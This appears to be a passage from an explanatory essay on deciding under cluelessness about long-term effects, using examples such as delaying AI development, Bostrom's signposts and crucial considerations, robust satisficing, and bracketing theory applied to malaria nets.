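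One might instead ask forecasters for the risk of catastrophe if governments pause AI and the risk if they don't. Accurate answers could still be misleading. Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI turns out to be obviously dangerous. If it does, the risk is 30% without a pause and 20% with one. Otherwise, the risk is 2% without a pause and 1% with one. Governments pause 80% of the time if the danger is obvious and 5% of the time if it isn't. The overall risk is then 16.2% given a pause and 3.4% given no pause, although pausing lowers the risk in both situations. The pause looks harmful because it is evidence that AI is dangerous. Anyone who wants to know what their choice would change needs causal estimates, which are much harder to check. If humanity survives after a pause, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

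### Signposts and crucial considerations

If an agent can't estimate changes in P directly, she might look for something easier to observe that tends to rise and fall with it. Maxipok gives utilitarians a score to maximise, like a chess program's, but Bostrom points out that they still have to break it down into more tangible parts.

Bostrom calls these parts signposts. For a signpost to be good, we must be able to tell from a distance whether an act takes us towards it, and we must have strong reasons to think that this is the right direction. "Maximise expected value" is no use as a signpost because we can't tell whether an act does it. The number of people in a room is no use either, because we can easily count them but don't know whether more would be better. Bostrom's tentative list includes more international cooperation, faster work on controlling AI and slower progress in nanotechnology.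 He finds it very difficult to say whether faster economic growth would be good or bad.

The main objection is that a simple score can mislead, even in chess. If a program stops searching just after its queen takes a pawn, it counts the pawn but not the queen it is about to lose. The mistake shows up a move later, and programmers have learned to make programs search further in such positions. A peace treaty that allowed a future aggressor to grow stronger might look like progress for decades before anyone noticed the mistake.

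Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for a discovery that would overturn our plans instead of just adjusting them. He imagines a hiker who is working out exactly how much water to carry and which way to walk, then notices that her compass magnet has come loose. A series of such discoveries can reverse a plan repeatedly, as he illustrates with an argument about whether to fund nanotechnology.

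Funding nanotechnology looks good at first because it could improve medicine and provide clean energy. But it could also produce terrible weapons. Someone will probably develop it anyway, though, so it would be better if responsible people got there first. If they are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. But perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins. Starting early would also give people more time to prepare, because a project that began with less knowledge would take longer. Then again, superintelligence could protect us from nanotechnology but not the reverse, so it would be better to delay nanotechnology until superintelligence arrives. Finally, opposing the funding might annoy the scientists whose cooperation we need.

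Bostrom sees no reason to think the argument ends there. He suggests that even a secretary who sets up a convenient mailing list for a computer science department might make the world worse in expectation, by slightly speeding up AI.

He advises utilitarians to assume that a new argument changes expected values less than it seems to. A simple model shows why. Suppose that n more crucial considerations remain to be found, and that each has an independent probability f of reversing the verdict. The present verdict will be right in the end if the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of

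½ + ½ × (1 − 2f)^n

Suppose five considerations remain, and each has a probability f of 20% of reversing the verdict. The chance that the verdict is right is then about 54%. If the reversals don't change the size of the stakes, the expected value of acting on the verdict is about 8% of what it seems. With trillions of lives at stake, 8% is still a great deal. But if f is 50%, the expected value is zero, and nobody knows what f is.

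### Keeping options open

Bostrom also recommends avoiding hasty and irrevocable acts, and improving civilisation's ability to think about these questions. As with the fragile credences discussed earlier, an agent who waits for more information can learn that an irrevocable act would be harmful before she does it.

Bostrom works out a policy of this kind for launching superintelligence. He uses a POMDP, the model of planning with a hidden state described earlier, and keeps it small enough to solve. The system's initial risk takes one of seven values, from 1% to 99%, and developers don't know which. They test the system each time their safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

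Tests like these can identify a terrible system but don't give a precise estimate of the risk. A system with a 10% risk of failing each test has a 59% chance of passing five in a row, and one with a 20% risk has a 33% chance. If both risks seemed equally likely beforehand, the developers would be only 64% confident after five passes that the risk was 10%.

The usual objection to keeping options open is that waiting may do harm. In the example of the four-year delay, the amount of harm determined whether the delay was beneficial overall. People may also never use the option they have preserved. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. A society that had postponed superintelligence for safety might postpone it again whenever the new date arrived.

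Similar reasoning might favour preventing extinction even if we don't know whether the future will be good. If humanity survives, later generations can find out more and change course, but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good argument if those generations will be wiser and free to act. It is weakest in the futures that are worse than extinction, because a tyrant who inflicts suffering on others is unlikely to give up power when he learns how bad that suffering is.

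### Doing well enough on many assumptions

The rule of robust satisficing is to choose an act that does well enough under a wide range of plausible assumptions, instead of the act with the highest expected value under one set. Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed methods based on this idea for long-term policy problems, and Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examined the rule in 2022.

Suppose the government in our example could also choose a one-year delay. If safety research achieves most early on, the shorter delay might cut the technology's risk by 0.25 percentage points, half as much as the four-year delay. The table shows how each option changes P, in percentage points.

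| Other risk added per year of delay | Four-year delay | One-year delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.05 | 0 |

If "well enough" means a gain of at least 0.05 points, the one-year delay succeeds in three rows and the four-year delay in two, while having no delay succeeds in none. When the one-year delay fails, it also loses very little.

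However, a threshold of 0.25 points would favour the four-year delay, since no other option ever reaches it. The result also depends on which rows are included. An analyst who counts the rows in which an option succeeds treats them as about equally likely, although the rule was meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss this problem and also ask why an agent should settle for "well enough" when she could choose the most robust option.

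In a 2020 paper, Thorstad and Mogensen defended heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. Such rules can work better than complicated ones when the extra information is unreliable. For example, investors who divide their money equally between funds often do about as well as those who try to calculate the best mixture, because the calculations rely on poor estimates. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that for ordinary decisions it can similarly be rational to follow a procedure that ignores the far future. However, we can check an investment rule against past returns, but we have no record of which rules turned out well over thousands of years. A rule that ignores the far future is also of little use in deciding whether to delay a technology for the sake of the far future.

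Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition in which 76 essays tried to answer arguments for cluelessness. Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that an agent with imprecise credences can still rule out any act that isn't best on any probability function in her set. This resembles the stricter rule discussed earlier for malaria nets. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the technology's risk by 0.3 points. If each year of delay adds less than 0.1 points of other risk, the four-year delay is better, and if it adds more than 0.05, the one-year delay is better. The two-year delay is never best, so the government can rule it out. It would do better to roll a die and choose the four-year delay on a one or two and the one-year delay otherwise. On every estimate, this gamble beats the two-year delay by about 0.03 points on average.

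Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument neat but objected that being best on one estimate is very weak support. The four-year delay is best if each year adds 0.05 points of other risk but would be disastrous if each year added 0.3.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed that one act can be better than another to some degree. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Suppose each year of delay adds between 0.05 and 0.15 points of other risk. The four-year delay then changes P by between −0.1 and +0.3 points. The midpoint is 0.1 and the half-width is 0.2, so the delay beats doing nothing with a score of 0.5. If the added risk could be as high as 0.2 points a year, the midpoint and the score would both be zero. Clifton doubts that anyone can say where such ranges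 end, so he thinks the measure will give little guidance. The judges saw promise in these approaches, but the essays did not significantly change their minds.

### Setting aside the effects we are clueless about

Many people think that if we are clueless about some effects of a choice, we should base the choice on the other effects. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop this idea into a precise theory called bracketing. They divide the value of an outcome among beneficiaries, who may be people, short episodes in people's lives or regions of space and time. An agent is clueless about a group of beneficiaries if some of her probability functions favour one act for that group and others favour the other act.

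They apply this to the choice between malaria nets and Make-A-Wish. In a slightly altered version of their example, the nets are worth 10 to a child they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. The only other beneficiary is the future, which is worth −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that they run out is 0.3 if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, and anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 if she chooses the nets. The total expected value is then

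Make-A-Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

Nets: between 10 − 80 + 10 = −60 and 10 − 20 + 40 = 30

The donor is clueless about the total, but only because she is clueless about the future. If she sets the future aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1. (The paper starts the range at 0.3 instead of 0.2. But then the future is never better off with the nets, so the donor wouldn't be clueless about it.)

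There are two versions of the theory. Bottom-up bracketing considers beneficiaries separately, leaves out those the agent is clueless about, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups about which she is not clueless, and recommends what is better for those groups. Both versions recommend the nets here, but they can disagree. Suppose Ann would be better off by 1 if we chose A instead of B. Compared with A, B would either give Bob 10 more and Carl 8 less, or give Carl 10 more and Bob 8 less, and we are clueless about which. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out Bob and Carl and recommends A for Ann's sake, even though B is better by 1 in total either way. Top-down bracketing recommends B, because we are not clueless about the three of them together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this kind of reason.

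One of the prize-winning essays that Aldred and Tremlett describe defends the bottom-up version. Its author, writing as "Impartial Partially", argues that our reasons to help come from individual people rather than from totals. Ann has a complaint if we choose B, but neither Bob nor Carl has a clear complaint if we choose A.

The main objection to both versions is that they can rank acts in a circle. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to people alive today. For the future, A is worth 0 and C is worth 5, but B could be worth anything from −20 to 20. When we compare A with B, we are clueless about the future, so we set it aside and A ranks higher. B ranks higher than C for the same reason. But when we compare C with A, we know both future values, so we count them, and C is better by 6 to 3. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time might pay a little to exchange A for C, then C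 for B, then B for A, and end up where she started with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids such losses. That answers the objection about losing money, but each of the three acts is still worse than one of the others.

The results also depend on how we divide up the beneficiaries. DiGiovanni, another author of the theory, suspects that the best-justified versions will give little guidance. Donating to buy nets probably helps some people in the far future and harms others, so we may remain clueless about whether it does more good than harm, even after deciding whom to count.

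Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term work over long-term work. But some existential risks are also near-term risks. If AI might kill everyone within 20 years, a pause in AI development affects the life expectancy of everyone alive, including the children protected by malaria nets. An agent who can tell that the pause would lower this risk can support it without considering the far future. If she can't tell whether it would lower or raise the risk, she is clueless about what it would do for each person now alive. If she counts whole lives, she must then set everyone aside, and bracketing gives her no answer. If she divides lives into short episodes, she can still count the pause's effects over the next year or two, when it matters least.
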